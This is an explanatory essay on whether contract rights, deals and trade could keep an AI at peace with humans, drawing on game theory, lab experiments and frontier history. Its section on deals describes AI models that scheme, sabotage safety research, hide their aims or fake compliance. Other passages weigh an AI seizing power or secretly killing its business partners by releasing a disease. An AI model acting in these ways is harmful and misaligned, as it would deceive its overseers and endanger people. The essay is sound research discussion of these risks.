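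Trade and attack tie on the test for risk dominance in the appendix's three-round example, although the appendix makes the stronger claim that trade is the only risk-dominant equilibrium. Attacking yields 2 or 10 and trading yields 0 or 12, so each averages 6 if the other side is equally likely to attack or trade. A fourth round would break the tie, since honest trade would then yield 16. Both sides still prefer trade to war in the three-round version, but the calculation does not show that trade is the safer choice.

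Economic dependence could produce the same kind of game without repetition. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that builds on the original game of attack or ignore, supposes that an AI already relies on people to run its data centres and that people rely on it for growth. Peace is worth 4,000 to each side, but an AI that attacks alone gets 3,000 and humans who attack alone get 2,000. If both attack, each gets 500. Peace becomes an equilibrium, and the AI does better by keeping it unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above two-thirds. With weaker dependence, peace is worth 3,500 to each side and a lone attack is worth 4,000 to the AI, so war is still the only equilibrium. These payoffs are also invented, but they show that interdependence helps only if it makes a lone attack worth less than peace.

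### Law as a signal, and the case for early rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that law can affect whether the parties trade or fight, because companies, judges and police usually follow the law as it stands. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract without legal authority, even if she thinks this would make everyone safer. This is their reply to a sceptic who might object that the parties will trade anyway if trade is worth more than war, and that no statute will stop them fighting if it is not.

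They add that law could help in a stag hunt even if it did not change the payoffs. By giving AI systems contract rights, humans would show that they value trade and intend to keep the peace, and each contract they honoured would be further evidence. When trade is worth 5,500, these signals only have to bring an AI's estimate of the chance that humans will attack below a third, but when it is worth 5,001, they would have to remove almost all doubt.

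This is also their argument for granting rights early, before any AI can attack. Humans could force a weak AI to work for nothing, so paying it would be a costly signal, which people would be unlikely to send unless they meant it. They concede in a footnote that free bargaining might be more profitable for humans than forced labour. In that case the signal would not be costly, but they think it would still show that humans gain from cooperation.

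Their main worry about early rights is that humans might find them hard to withdraw. They think this risk is small, because people would quickly unite against AI systems that had tried to seize power. That may reassure humans, but it weakens the signal, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily cancel whenever they feel threatened.

Mohseni (2026) gives another argument for acting early in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The paper models two periods in which an AI's bargaining position may change and humans can halt its development after the first. Suppose humans and the AI each get 10 in the first period. If development continues, the AI could produce much more, but humans would have less bargaining power, so the AI would get 100 and humans 4. Humans would therefore halt development and both would stay at 10, even though both would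 prefer a split of 92 for the AI and 12 for humans. The AI could prevent the halt by committing to that split in advance. Mohseni thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if made while humans still have leverage, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

### Whether rights would make an AI too powerful

An AI that can own property can also accumulate it. It could use its money to buy computing power that makes it more capable, or to buy weapons and political influence. Trade might then only delay an attack until the AI was certain to win.

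Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously but think rights would still reduce the overall danger. They argue that rights matter mainly for systems that humans can't easily control but that still have something to fear or gain from humans. In their model, such a system would attack if it had no rights, so at worst rights delay a war that would have happened anyway. The delay makes things worse only if the AI uses its rights to become powerful enough that it no longer needs peace.

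Whether rights make humans safer depends largely on how likely an attack would be without them. Suppose that humans would lose half of all wars fought now, and that rights would cut the chance of war to 15% but ensure that humans lost any war that happened. If war would be certain without rights, granting them reduces the chance of human defeat from 50% to 15%. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, granting them increases the chance of defeat from 10% to 15%. The claim that rights are safer on balance therefore relies heavily on assuming that the parties start in a prisoner's dilemma.

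Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving itself without human oversight or investing in weapons or political influence, and could require it to record how it used its computing power. An AI with property and contracts has something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Courts would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape human control, because such a violation might do no immediate harm. These penalties work only while courts can impose them, so the duties would have to stop an AI from becoming too powerful for courts to punish.

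Humans could also give an AI more to lose by attacking. A system for shutting down a dangerous AI would make attacking less attractive even if it had only a moderate chance of success. They could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose a war. That might be a major loss for an AI, while people could still do most of their ordinary computing on other chips.

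An AI could also harm people without openly attacking them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports the proposal with the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can openly buy or make paperclips, and it would risk losing that opportunity by committing theft or fraud. A commenter objected that such an AI would still look for profitable ways to break the law, whatever the law prohibited. In the commenter's example, the AI might secretly release a disease, despite a 40% chance of getting caught, if the death of its human business partners would double its wealth.

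Barnett replies that suitable laws would give most AI systems good reason to cooperate, though not those that valued stealing for its own sake. The objection still exposes a gap in the model, in which an attack always ends trade. An AI that harmed people in secret could keep trading with the survivors, so the prospect of future trade would deter it only to the extent that it expected humans to find out.

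### Deals with AI models

Since 2025, some researchers have proposed deals with AI models that would not have to wait for new laws. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests paying models that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to seize power. In return, such a model might reveal its true aims, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. It has few good alternatives, since it is unlikely to win a conflict and its developer will soon replace it with a model that may have different goals.

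Redwood Research considers credible commitment the main obstacle. A developer could learn what it wanted to know and then refuse to pay, and a model that is not a legal person could not sue. A foundation could hold money for the model, with trustees legally bound, as far as possible, to represent the model's interests. It would keep most of the money until humans could judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal. Like a bond held by a third party, this arrangement depends on the holder's honesty. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) offers another solution, which relies less on courts and more on particular people keeping their word.

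In Salib and Goldstein's model, the prospect of future trade is one of the main reasons for each side to keep its word. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that developers, researchers or private funders could start on their own, and does not assume that they will deal with the same AI again. If they do not, neither side has this reason to keep its word, although a developer may want a good reputation with later models.

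Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one small test, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some cases they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests that an offer can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't suggest that payment was the reason.

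Developers often test models in invented situations without telling them, so a model may mistake a real offer for another test. Transformer describes a proposal that developers mark genuine offers with a label they never use falsely, and compensate models they have deceived in tests. But if a developer pays for evidence of past scheming, a model could scheme in order to sell the evidence. Salib told Transformer that confessing might leave the model worse off anyway, because its developer could respond by modifying it or refusing to release it.

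AI systems had no legal rights or duties when Salib and Goldstein published their article in 2026, and such rights were still only a proposal that November. Mohseni argued that month that legal rights would support trade only while the AI gained more from trading than from defecting. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026), published the same month, called for a social contract between humans and AI systems to replace one-sided human control. For now, anyone who wants to make an enforceable promise to an AI has to make it to a person or organisation acting on the AI's behalf.

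## Whether a longer future favours trade or attack

Salib and Goldstein rely on a long future to make trade worth more than attack. Patience helps in the goods game too, where a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 can keep both sides from cheating. But a longer future also gives whoever seizes an oil field more time to profit from it, and a patient attacker will take those later profits into account.

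In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker gets a fixed sum of 5,000, however patient it is. If the attacker instead won land that yields 5 a round forever, the value of attacking would also depend on patience. When the discount factor δ is 0.999, the land is worth 5,000 and endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3,000. When δ is 0.9999, they are worth 50,000 and 30,000. Patience raises both values in the same proportion, so it never makes trade the better choice.

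Some economists argue that patience can cause a war between rivals who would otherwise settle. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued this in 2000 using a model with a fixed end. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, give a version with no fixed end and test it in a laboratory.

### How patience can make war pay

In their model, two sides divide a prize, such as the income from an oil field, in every round. They can agree on how to divide each round's prize, but they can't make a binding agreement to disarm, so each pays for arms in every round of peace. If either refuses to settle, they fight. The fight destroys part of that round's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

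Suppose that the two sides are equally strong and would divide the prize equally. Let *Y* be the prize in each round, *e* what each side spends on arms, and φ the share of the prize that survives a fight. Peace is worth

(*Y*/2 − *e*) / (1 − δ)

to each side. A fight gives each an even chance of winning, and is worth

φ*Y*/2 − *e* + (*Y*/2) × δ / (1 − δ).

Fighting is therefore better if

δ*e* / (1 − δ) > (1 − φ)*Y* / 2.

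The left-hand side is the present value of the arms a side would no longer have to buy, and the right-hand side is its half of the damage. A side gains from war only by saving on arms, because an even chance of winning the whole prize is worth the same on average as having half of it for certain.

If *Y* is 100, *e* is 10 and φ is 0.6, each side expects to lose 20 now by going to war and to save 10 in every later round, so war is better than peace if δ is above two-thirds. Peace is worth 80 to each side and war 70 when δ is 0.5, but peace is worth 400 and war 470 when δ is 0.9.

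The threat of retaliation keeps traders honest in the goods game, but it does not deter attack here because the loser cannot retaliate. A known last round ruins trade in the goods game but brings peace here, because an attack near the end saves little spending on arms. If future payoffs count in full, a side that attacks with two rounds to go loses 20 to save 10, while one that attacks with ten rounds to go loses 20 to save 90.

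In an appendix, McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose how much to arm. Patience then makes war more likely in another way, because a side that cares more about the future spends more on arms to win it. If half the prize survives a fight, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending. If φ is 0.6 and the odds follow the usual rule with *m* = 1, war is the better choice once δ is above about 0.39. At that threshold, each side would spend about 31 on arms.

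### How much trade it takes to keep the peace

The rivals in this model do not trade with each other, so an attacker has no trade to lose. McBride and Skaperdas do not add any, but the calculation is short. Suppose that each side also gains *g* from trade in every round of peace, and that a fight ends this trade at once and for good. War now pays only if

δ*e* − *g* > (1 − δ)(1 − φ)*Y* / 2.

The right-hand side is never negative, so if *g* is at least as large as *e*, war does not pay at any δ below 1. With the same numbers as before:

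| Gain from trade each round (*g*) | Advantage of peace over war when δ is 0.5 | Advantage of peace over war when δ is 0.9 | War pays if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −70 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20 | −20 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | never |
| 15 | 40 | 80 | never |

A longer future makes peace safer if each side gains more from trade (*g*) than it spends guarding against its partner (*e*), and more dangerous if it gains less. People who expect future trade to keep the peace and economists of conflict can therefore both be right, about different pairs of rivals. A court that enforces ordinary contracts can help by raising *g*, even if it can't reduce *e*.

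Some assumptions behind this result make peace look easier than it is, including the assumption that trade leaves spending on arms unchanged. In the land dispute that Skaperdas and Syropoulos analyse, the prospect of trade made both sides arm more heavily. If trade worth 12 a round raised *e* from 10 to 15, it would no longer rule out war. The calculation also assumes that the winner keeps none of the gains from trade. If the winner could take over the loser's business and keep half of their combined gains, *g* would have to be at least 20 instead of 10.

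Other assumptions make war look too attractive. A winner with other enemies would still need arms. If it kept spending 10 a round, war would save each side only 5 a round on average, so trade worth 5 would be enough to rule war out. McBride and Skaperdas also assume that the damage lasts for only one round. If it were permanent, each side in the example would expect to lose 20 in every round to save 10, and war would not be worthwhile, however patient they were. They treat elimination as no worse than receiving nothing, though few people or governments would agree.

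The result also depends on the two sides being unable to trust each other to disarm. If they could, war would save them nothing. McBride and Skaperdas accept that patient rivals have more reason to build courts and other institutions that could enforce an agreement to disarm. But these institutions take time and money to build, and the rivals may fight first.

### Trade that continues after a war

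The calculation above assumes that war destroys a trading partner, but many rivals trade mainly with outsiders. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, study the kind of country that Skaperdas and Vaidya describe, where two groups make butter or guns and compete for oil-producing land. Here the groups can settle or fight a civil war, and the winner can keep selling oil abroad.

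Suppose each group has 100 units of labour, they dispute 400 units of land, and people spend half their income on oil and half on butter. A war destroys 40% of the land and remaining labour for one round, and the winner never has to arm again. If δ is 0.5, both groups do better by settling, whatever the world price of oil. If δ is 0.9, both do better by settling only if the world price of oil is below about 0.15 units of butter or above 11.25. Without foreign trade, the price in a settled country would be about 0.36.

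When oil is very cheap, the groups have little to fight over and buy few guns. When it is extremely expensive, a war would destroy oil worth far more than the labour it would save. At prices in between, patient groups do better by fighting once than by arming indefinitely.

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, two groups may fight even when both would be better off settling. War is always an equilibrium because either group can start one, and the other then has to arm for it. A settlement lasts only if neither group can gain by arming more heavily and attacking. They find that a longer future makes it more likely that war is the only equilibrium, and that better terms of trade can turn a settlement into a war or a war into a settlement, depending on how destructive war is and how patient the groups are. Trade with outsiders is therefore a much less reliable source of peace than trade that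 the rivals would lose by fighting.

### What people did in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer paired them anonymously, and each student chose either to split a prize of 100 points or to "flip" for it. Both paid a fee of 30 points, which represented spending on arms. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in that round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in that round and earned nothing in later ones.

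The students chose only once in each match, before the first round. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and in theory flipping pays if it is above one-third. Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in a 2005 experiment, in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they were more likely to meet again. Here a longer future made people less likely to settle:

| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
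|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Most of the change came when the chance of a future rose from zero to 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, but 5 never flipped and 3 always did. After the experiment, 52 students said that a longer future had made them more likely to flip and explained why. Two-thirds of them had behaved as the theory predicts, compared with a fifth of the others.

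The experiment is good evidence that many people will choose a fight when fighting has the higher expected payoff. It is weaker evidence about real rivals, because the students could not bargain, choose their arms or trade, and the loser of a flip lost less than a dollar. Some students also seem to have liked gambling or misunderstood the game, since about half of the pairs failed to settle even when the game had no future and flipping lowered each side's payoff by 15 points on average.

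For evidence outside the laboratory, McBride and Skaperdas point to civil wars, which have lasted more than seven years on average since the Second World War. By then, they argue, both sides should know how strong the other is, so misjudgement alone cannot explain why they keep fighting. They think each side may be gambling on a lasting advantage. But a seven-year war is not much like a single decisive fight, although they say their result also holds when eliminating the loser takes a series of battles.

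Every fight in their experiment did the same damage. Smith, Houser and colleagues object in *The Costs of Conflict* that this assumption would make a fistfight as destructive as a battle with tanks. They had 108 students at George Mason University each buy up to five units of arms and then choose whether to share a prize of 100 or fight for it. Students who shared the prize divided it in proportion to their arms, which they had to buy again every round. The chance of another round was always 0.75, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

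In one version, a fight permanently reduced the prize by 10. In another, it did so by 10 for every unit of arms that either student had bought. When a unit cost 10, students chose to fight 72% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second. In theory, heavier arms do not make war more attractive in the second version, however long the match is likely to last, because each unit costs 10 in every later round of peace but would destroy 10 in every round once a war had started.

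One weakness of this comparison is that students in the second version bought about three units each, so a fight destroyed around 60 of the 100 instead of 10. They may have avoided fights because fighting would destroy most of the prize, whatever caused the damage.

Smith and colleagues also raised the price of arms from 10 to 30. In the version where arms caused the damage, students bought fewer of them and fought 55% of the time instead of 38%. This fits the idea that expensive arms make peace costlier and smaller arsenals make war less destructive. But students made losses about 30% of the time when arms were expensive, and the experimenters rounded any overall loss in a match up to zero, which may have encouraged gambling. The experiment also cannot show whether a longer future has a different effect when arms cause the damage, because the chance of another round never changed.

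### When one side is growing stronger

A side that expects to become weaker can also gain by going to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that the two sides may then fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war, because the rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. A war that the declining side starts for this reason is called a preventive war.

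Suppose that two sides dispute territory that yields 100 a round, and that a war would permanently destroy 20% of its value. The declining side would win a war today with a probability of 70%, but from the next round on its chance falls to 30%. When δ is 0.9, fighting now is worth

0.7 × 80 / (1 − 0.9) = 560

to the declining side.

The most that it can get by waiting is the whole 100 this round and, after that, everything except what its rival could get by fighting. The rival could by then expect 0.7 × 80, or 56 a round, which leaves 44. Waiting is therefore worth at most

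100 + 0.9 × 44 / (1 − 0.9) = 496,

so the declining side attacks.

Both sides would do better than by fighting today if the declining side received 60 a round for ever and its rival received 40. These shares would be worth 600 and 400, compared with 560 and 240 from a war. But one round later, the rival could demand 56 and threaten to fight for it. The declining side knows this, so it does not believe any promise by the rival to keep accepting 40.

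Greater patience (a higher δ) makes the problem worse. When δ is 0.5, the declining side can expect 112 from war and up to 144 from waiting, so the rising side can keep the peace by offering it 68 of the first round's 100. In this example, war becomes unavoidable when δ exceeds about 0.79.

Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. War follows if the increase in what the rising side can secure by force is larger than what the two sides together would save by avoiding war today. When δ is 0.9, the rising side can secure 240 by fighting now. Next round it could secure 560, which is worth 504 today, an increase of 264. Peace saves only 200, so the condition is met. When δ is 0.5, the increase is 8 and peace saves 40. Powell shows that the same condition covers wars in which the side that strikes first has an advantage, because a side that holds back lets the advantage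 pass to its enemy.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the rising side's chance of winning grows from 30% to 70% in ten equal steps. The first step would increase what that side could secure by only about 5, far less than the 200 that peace saves. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause such wars as exceedingly rare.

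A rising side might also be able to prevent war by paying the declining side enough in advance. In the example, the declining side would need 164 in the first round, but the territory yields only 100. The two sides could avoid war if the rising side could borrow the other 64. McBride and Skaperdas stress that advance payments would not help in their model, where two equal sides fight to escape the cost of arming.

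The two sides could also bargain over the shift in power itself, for example by agreeing that the rising side will not build a new fortress. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has shown that such an agreement can remove the problem if the two sides can keep it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also object that the theory explains why these wars begin, but not how fighting could solve the problem without completely destroying one side, and many wars end with both sides surviving.

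Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reports a laboratory test of Fearon's argument, with 36 people in each of two groups. In each pair, one player offered the other a share of a resource worth 1 a round. If the other player refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the match. The player who received the offer had a 70% chance of winning this lottery in the first round and 30% after that. The chance of another round was 30% for one group and 70% for the other.

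In theory, players with the longer future should refuse every first-round offer, while those with the shorter future should be offered 0.73 and accept it. In practice, both groups at first refused a little over half the time. After playing every possible partner once, they repeated the exercise. In the repeat, players with the longer future refused 63% of first-round offers and those with the shorter future refused 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which the two groups refused 61% and 35% of the time, respectively.

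The results lean the way Fearon's argument predicts, but they are far from its all-or-nothing answer. People with the shorter future often refused because the offers were too low, averaging 0.63 even the second time. Tingley thinks players were learning the logic of the game as they played. In a follow-up with a game theory class, students who had attended a lecture on repeated games refused somewhat more often than those who hadn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

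### Why trade may not reassure the weaker side

Trade gives a rising power something to lose by fighting. This may not solve the problem, because the declining side cares about its own share of the gains, and its rival may soon be able to dictate that share.

Suppose peaceful trade adds 50 a round to the 100 that the territory yields. If the rising side can set the terms from the second round on, it has to offer the declining side only 24 a round, which is what that side could then expect from fighting. Those later rounds are worth 216 today to the declining side. Even if it also received the whole 150 in the first round, waiting would be worth only 366, compared with 560 from attacking now. Trade worth 100 a round would not prevent the war either, because the rising side would take almost all of the gain.

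A small but secure share of the gains from trade would do more to keep the peace. Without trade, waiting was worth up to 496 to the declining side, assuming favourably that the rising side would take no more than it could win by force. If someone both sides trusted also guaranteed the declining side 10 a round from trade, waiting would be worth up to 596, which is enough for the declining side to keep the peace. The guarantor would have to be strong enough to enforce this against the rising side even after that side had grown. Mohseni's proposal for an AI to commit itself in advance faces the same difficulty.

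Monteiro and Debs cite the political scientist Dale Copeland for a similar view, that trade may reinforce peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off. They add that such accounts do not explain what these fears are based on, which makes the claim hard to test. Once a state has gone to war, it is easy to conclude that it feared losing its trade.

### How a long future prolongs haggling

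A long future can delay trade even when neither side is considering an attack. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as it does in the goods game, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since those terms will last longer.

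Fearon models the first stage as a contest in which two states each wait for the other to give in. Suppose that the gains from cooperation are worth 1 a year and that only two deals are possible. One gives the first state 0.7 and the second 0.3, and the other does the reverse. Until they agree, each loses 0.5 a year. If neither gives in at once, the average delay in years is

0.25 / *r*,

where *r* is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. At a rate of 5% they take five years on average to agree, and at 1% they take 25. A patient state has more to gain from the better deal and loses less by waiting another year.

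But the longer delay wastes the same share of the gains. Each state is willing to give in at any moment, so on average it gets no more than the worse deal would bring today. Together, the two states therefore get only 60% of what an immediate agreement would be worth, whether the rate is 5% or 1%.

States agree sooner if the benefits of a deal will not last. Central banks that want to stabilise a currency have little time to argue over who should do more, but an arms treaty may bind both sides for decades, so each has more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon thinks that such hard bargaining helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. He adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that neither would keep. Historians can therefore study mostly negotiations where enforcement looked possible, which may make haggling seem a more common obstacle than cheating.

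Haggling also makes trade less effective at preventing attack. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, when two equally armed sides do not trade and δ is 0.9, each gains 70 more from fighting than from peace. Trade worth 10 a round is worth 100 if it starts today, which is enough to outweigh that gain. If the sides take four rounds to agree on a price, the same trade is worth only about 66, so attacking now is again the better choice.

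## Whether a much stronger party will trade or take

In most of the examples so far, an attacker risked that its victim would win the fight, arm for the next one, or at least refuse to trade again. A weak enough party can't deter an attacker in any of these ways. If an armed caravan robs a village that cannot defend itself or move away, and the villagers refuse to trade the next year, the caravan can rob them again. Strong parties have still traded with weak ones for long periods, and their reasons bear on whether an AI far more capable than people would trade with them.

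### Treaties and battles in North America

White settlers and Native Americans often claimed the same land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) ask why the two groups fought over it more and more as the frontier moved west. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, each side in their model could press or abandon its claim, and if both pressed, they could agree on an exchange or fight. Fighting takes lives and resources, so both should normally prefer a deal.

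Anderson and McChesney's answer is partly that the people who wanted the land stopped paying for the wars. Settlers at first had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but a standing army passed the cost to taxpayers. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an article hostile to federal policy, quotes their further point that an army creates a class of soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

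Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to whichever side holds it. A war would cost the settlers 20 and the tribe 10, and negotiating a treaty would cost the settlers 15.

| | What settlers expect from war | Most they would pay for the land | Least the tribe would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settlers have a 60% chance of winning and pay their own war costs** | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| **Settlers have an 85% chance and pay their own war costs** | 65 | 20 | 5 |
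| **Settlers have an 85% chance and taxpayers pay their war costs** | 85 | 0 | 5 |

When the settlers grow stronger, the price falls but they still buy. They fight in the last case because someone else pays, even though the war costs a total of 30 and a treaty would cost 15.

Historical counts of treaties and battles partly fit this account. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army grew during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased.

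The timing does not fit the standing-army explanation neatly, though. *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* dates it to 1865, which is too late to explain why battles overtook treaties a generation earlier. Railways and settlement were also expanding onto the Great Plains in these decades, so the army was not the only change. Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871, so the treaty count is zero after that whether or not bargaining continued.

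Some treaties were seizures rather than trades. In 1835 a group of Cherokee who had no authority to act for their nation signed away its land in the south-east, and the army later marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma. A tally of treaties and battles would count the 1835 agreement as a treaty. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains says the colonizing powers used treaties for pragmatic reasons while they lacked the strength to defeat the tribes. Once the balance of population had shifted in their favor, it adds, buyers often obtained consent through fraud and duress, as when the Lakotas surrendered the Black Hills in 1877.

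Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, gives better evidence on the terms. He used software to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and placed them on a scale of harshness. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He found little change after 1871, when the House of Representatives gained more say over such agreements.

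That was before either date for the standing army, so the army can't explain why the bargains worsened, though it may help explain the later wars. The worse bargains match the second row of the table, where a stronger buyer pays less but still buys.

A stronger party could also agree to a price and then not pay it. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, and *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the federal government reneged on the payments. By 1862 thousands of settlers were moving onto Santee land, and the crops had failed. The Santee tried to take the land back by force and lost within about a month.

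### Selling ivory to people who could steal it

In the late nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen carried cloth, gin, tobacco and beads from the Angolan coast to villages deep in the interior, and came back with ivory, beeswax and rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns and could disappear towards the coast after a raid, while the villagers rarely travelled far. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) asks why the caravans did not steal everything.

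A village could not fight back or avoid the caravan, but it could decide how much to have on hand. The following payoffs to the caravan are invented, but their order is the one Leeson assumes:

| | Caravan plunders | Caravan trades | Caravan stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Village keeps a large stock** | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Village keeps only what it needs** | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A caravan that expects a large stock will come and plunder it, so the village keeps very little. The caravan then stays home, and neither gains anything.

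Credit solves this problem by letting the caravan pay on arrival, when there is still almost nothing to steal, for ivory that the villagers collect afterwards. The deal is worth 6δ to the caravan, where the discount factor δ now covers the wait between payment and delivery. That is better than staying home if δ is above two-thirds.

The villagers could drink the gin and never collect any ivory. But the caravan can return and seize what the village does have, so the strength that ruled out an ordinary sale makes the villagers' promise credible, which helps both sides. Leeson mentions a trader who took ten men and ten goats from a chief who had not repaid him. However, Leeson's payoffs leave out the work that villagers save by defaulting. They would still default if collecting the ivory were a greater burden than the caravan's revenge.

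A debt also gave the caravan a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from robbing them. Villagers stretched out their repayments, sometimes for years, so they never held much at once. They asked for advances in goods they would soon use up, which the caravan could not take back.

Leeson's evidence comes mainly from about 20 European travellers. Credit appears rarely in records from the first half of the century and often in the second half, after Portugal had banned the Angolan slave trade and caravans had turned to ivory, rubber and wax. He would expect this, because raiders can seize people at once but can't seize wax that nobody has gathered. The difference may also reflect thinner records from the earlier decades. Either way, trade was extensive by the end of the century, when Angola exported nearly $4 million a year in legal goods from remote interior producers.

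Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they could not hide. Suppose plundering such a village is worth 5 to a caravan. Trading on credit is then better only for caravans with a δ above about 0.83, and less patient ones will raid.

These villages charged every caravan tribute for permission to trade. A caravan with a δ of 0.95 values the trade at 5.7, so it will pay up to 0.7 rather than plunder. The tribute did not stop the impatient caravans, but it worked like an insurance premium that the patient ones paid to cover the damage the others did. If four caravans in five are patient, a tribute of 0.7 covers an average loss of up to 2.8 per raid.

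The terms also depended on competition. Leeson accepts that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers barely more than they got from subsistence living. But one traveller complained that some villagers already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

### The bandit who settles down

A strong party may do better by ruling the weak permanently than by trading with them. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1993. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. If he settles in one place and keeps other bandits out, he has a reason to leave people enough that planting again is worthwhile. Olson called him a stationary bandit and thought many governments had begun this way.

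Suppose people would grow 100 units of grain if nobody took any, and grow 1 unit less for every 1% they expect to lose. At a tax of 20%, they grow 80 and the bandit gets 16. At 80%, they grow 20 and he again gets 16. He does best at 50%, when they grow 50 and he gets 25.

He could also take the whole 50 at harvest. But if people then grew only 5 in each later season, and he took that too, he would be better off taxing them as long as

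25 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which requires a δ of at least 0.56. A bandit who expects someone to overthrow him next year has a low δ and takes everything, much like North's ruler in a fiscal crisis.

Olson called the bandit's stake in what his subjects produce an encompassing interest. It gives him reason to help them as well as to spare them. If a ditch costs 8 to dig and adds 20 to the harvest, he digs it, because he gets half of the extra grain, or 10. If it costs 12, he doesn't, even though the ditch would add more to the harvest than it cost.

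People are much better off under this bandit than under a series of roving ones, but he pays them nothing for what he takes. He restrains himself only because they will produce more next season, so his restraint lasts only as long as he wants what they produce.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

A weak party might still have something to sell even if the strong one is better at everything. It may have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that it gives up less to do them than the strong party would.

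Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is twice as fast, but her half hour is worth $500 in legal fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

In the example, Betty's pay is also limited by the value of the time she saves Alice. If Alice could do her taxes in one minute, she would pay at most about $17 for Betty's hour of work. The principle guarantees that some wage would leave both better off than if they had no dealings, but not that Betty could live on it.

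The argument from comparative advantage also tacitly assumes that the only alternative to trading is being left alone. If Alice could empty Betty's bank account without any consequences, she might gain $20,000 instead of $200. If she could force Betty to do the taxes for nothing, she would save $500. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no contact, but not that it is better than robbery or forced labour, which may be real options for a much stronger party.

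Two parties who expect to trade many times may still prefer trade to robbery, as in the contract game between humans and AI. But this preference depends on how much the stronger party gains from each trade, and that gain can become very small.

### Human labour as something to sell to AI

Salib and Goldstein accept that their case for AI rights fails if people have nothing to offer. An AI might at first buy resources, such as land or minerals, that it can use better than their owners. Once it has bought them, though, that reason to trade is gone. They conclude that in the long run, human labour has to stay valuable to AI systems, or the AI's best choice is to seize what humans have.

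They first suggest that people may stay better than AI at some tasks for longer than expected, such as folding laundry and delicate work that needs human hands. They also note that AI systems make surprising mistakes, that training data for some tasks may be hard to get, and that AI systems trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs.

Some of these examples are already dated. The reports Salib and Goldstein cite on laundry robots are from 2022 and January 2024, and the elementary mistakes come from models of 2024 and early 2025. By late 2026 the best models were solving research problems in mathematics, and robots had begun to handle varied objects in factories, though they still failed at many physical tasks. Salib and Goldstein do not rely on any one example. They expect the general human advantage in physical work to fade fairly soon, and think AI will probably become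 more efficient than people at everything it values eventually.

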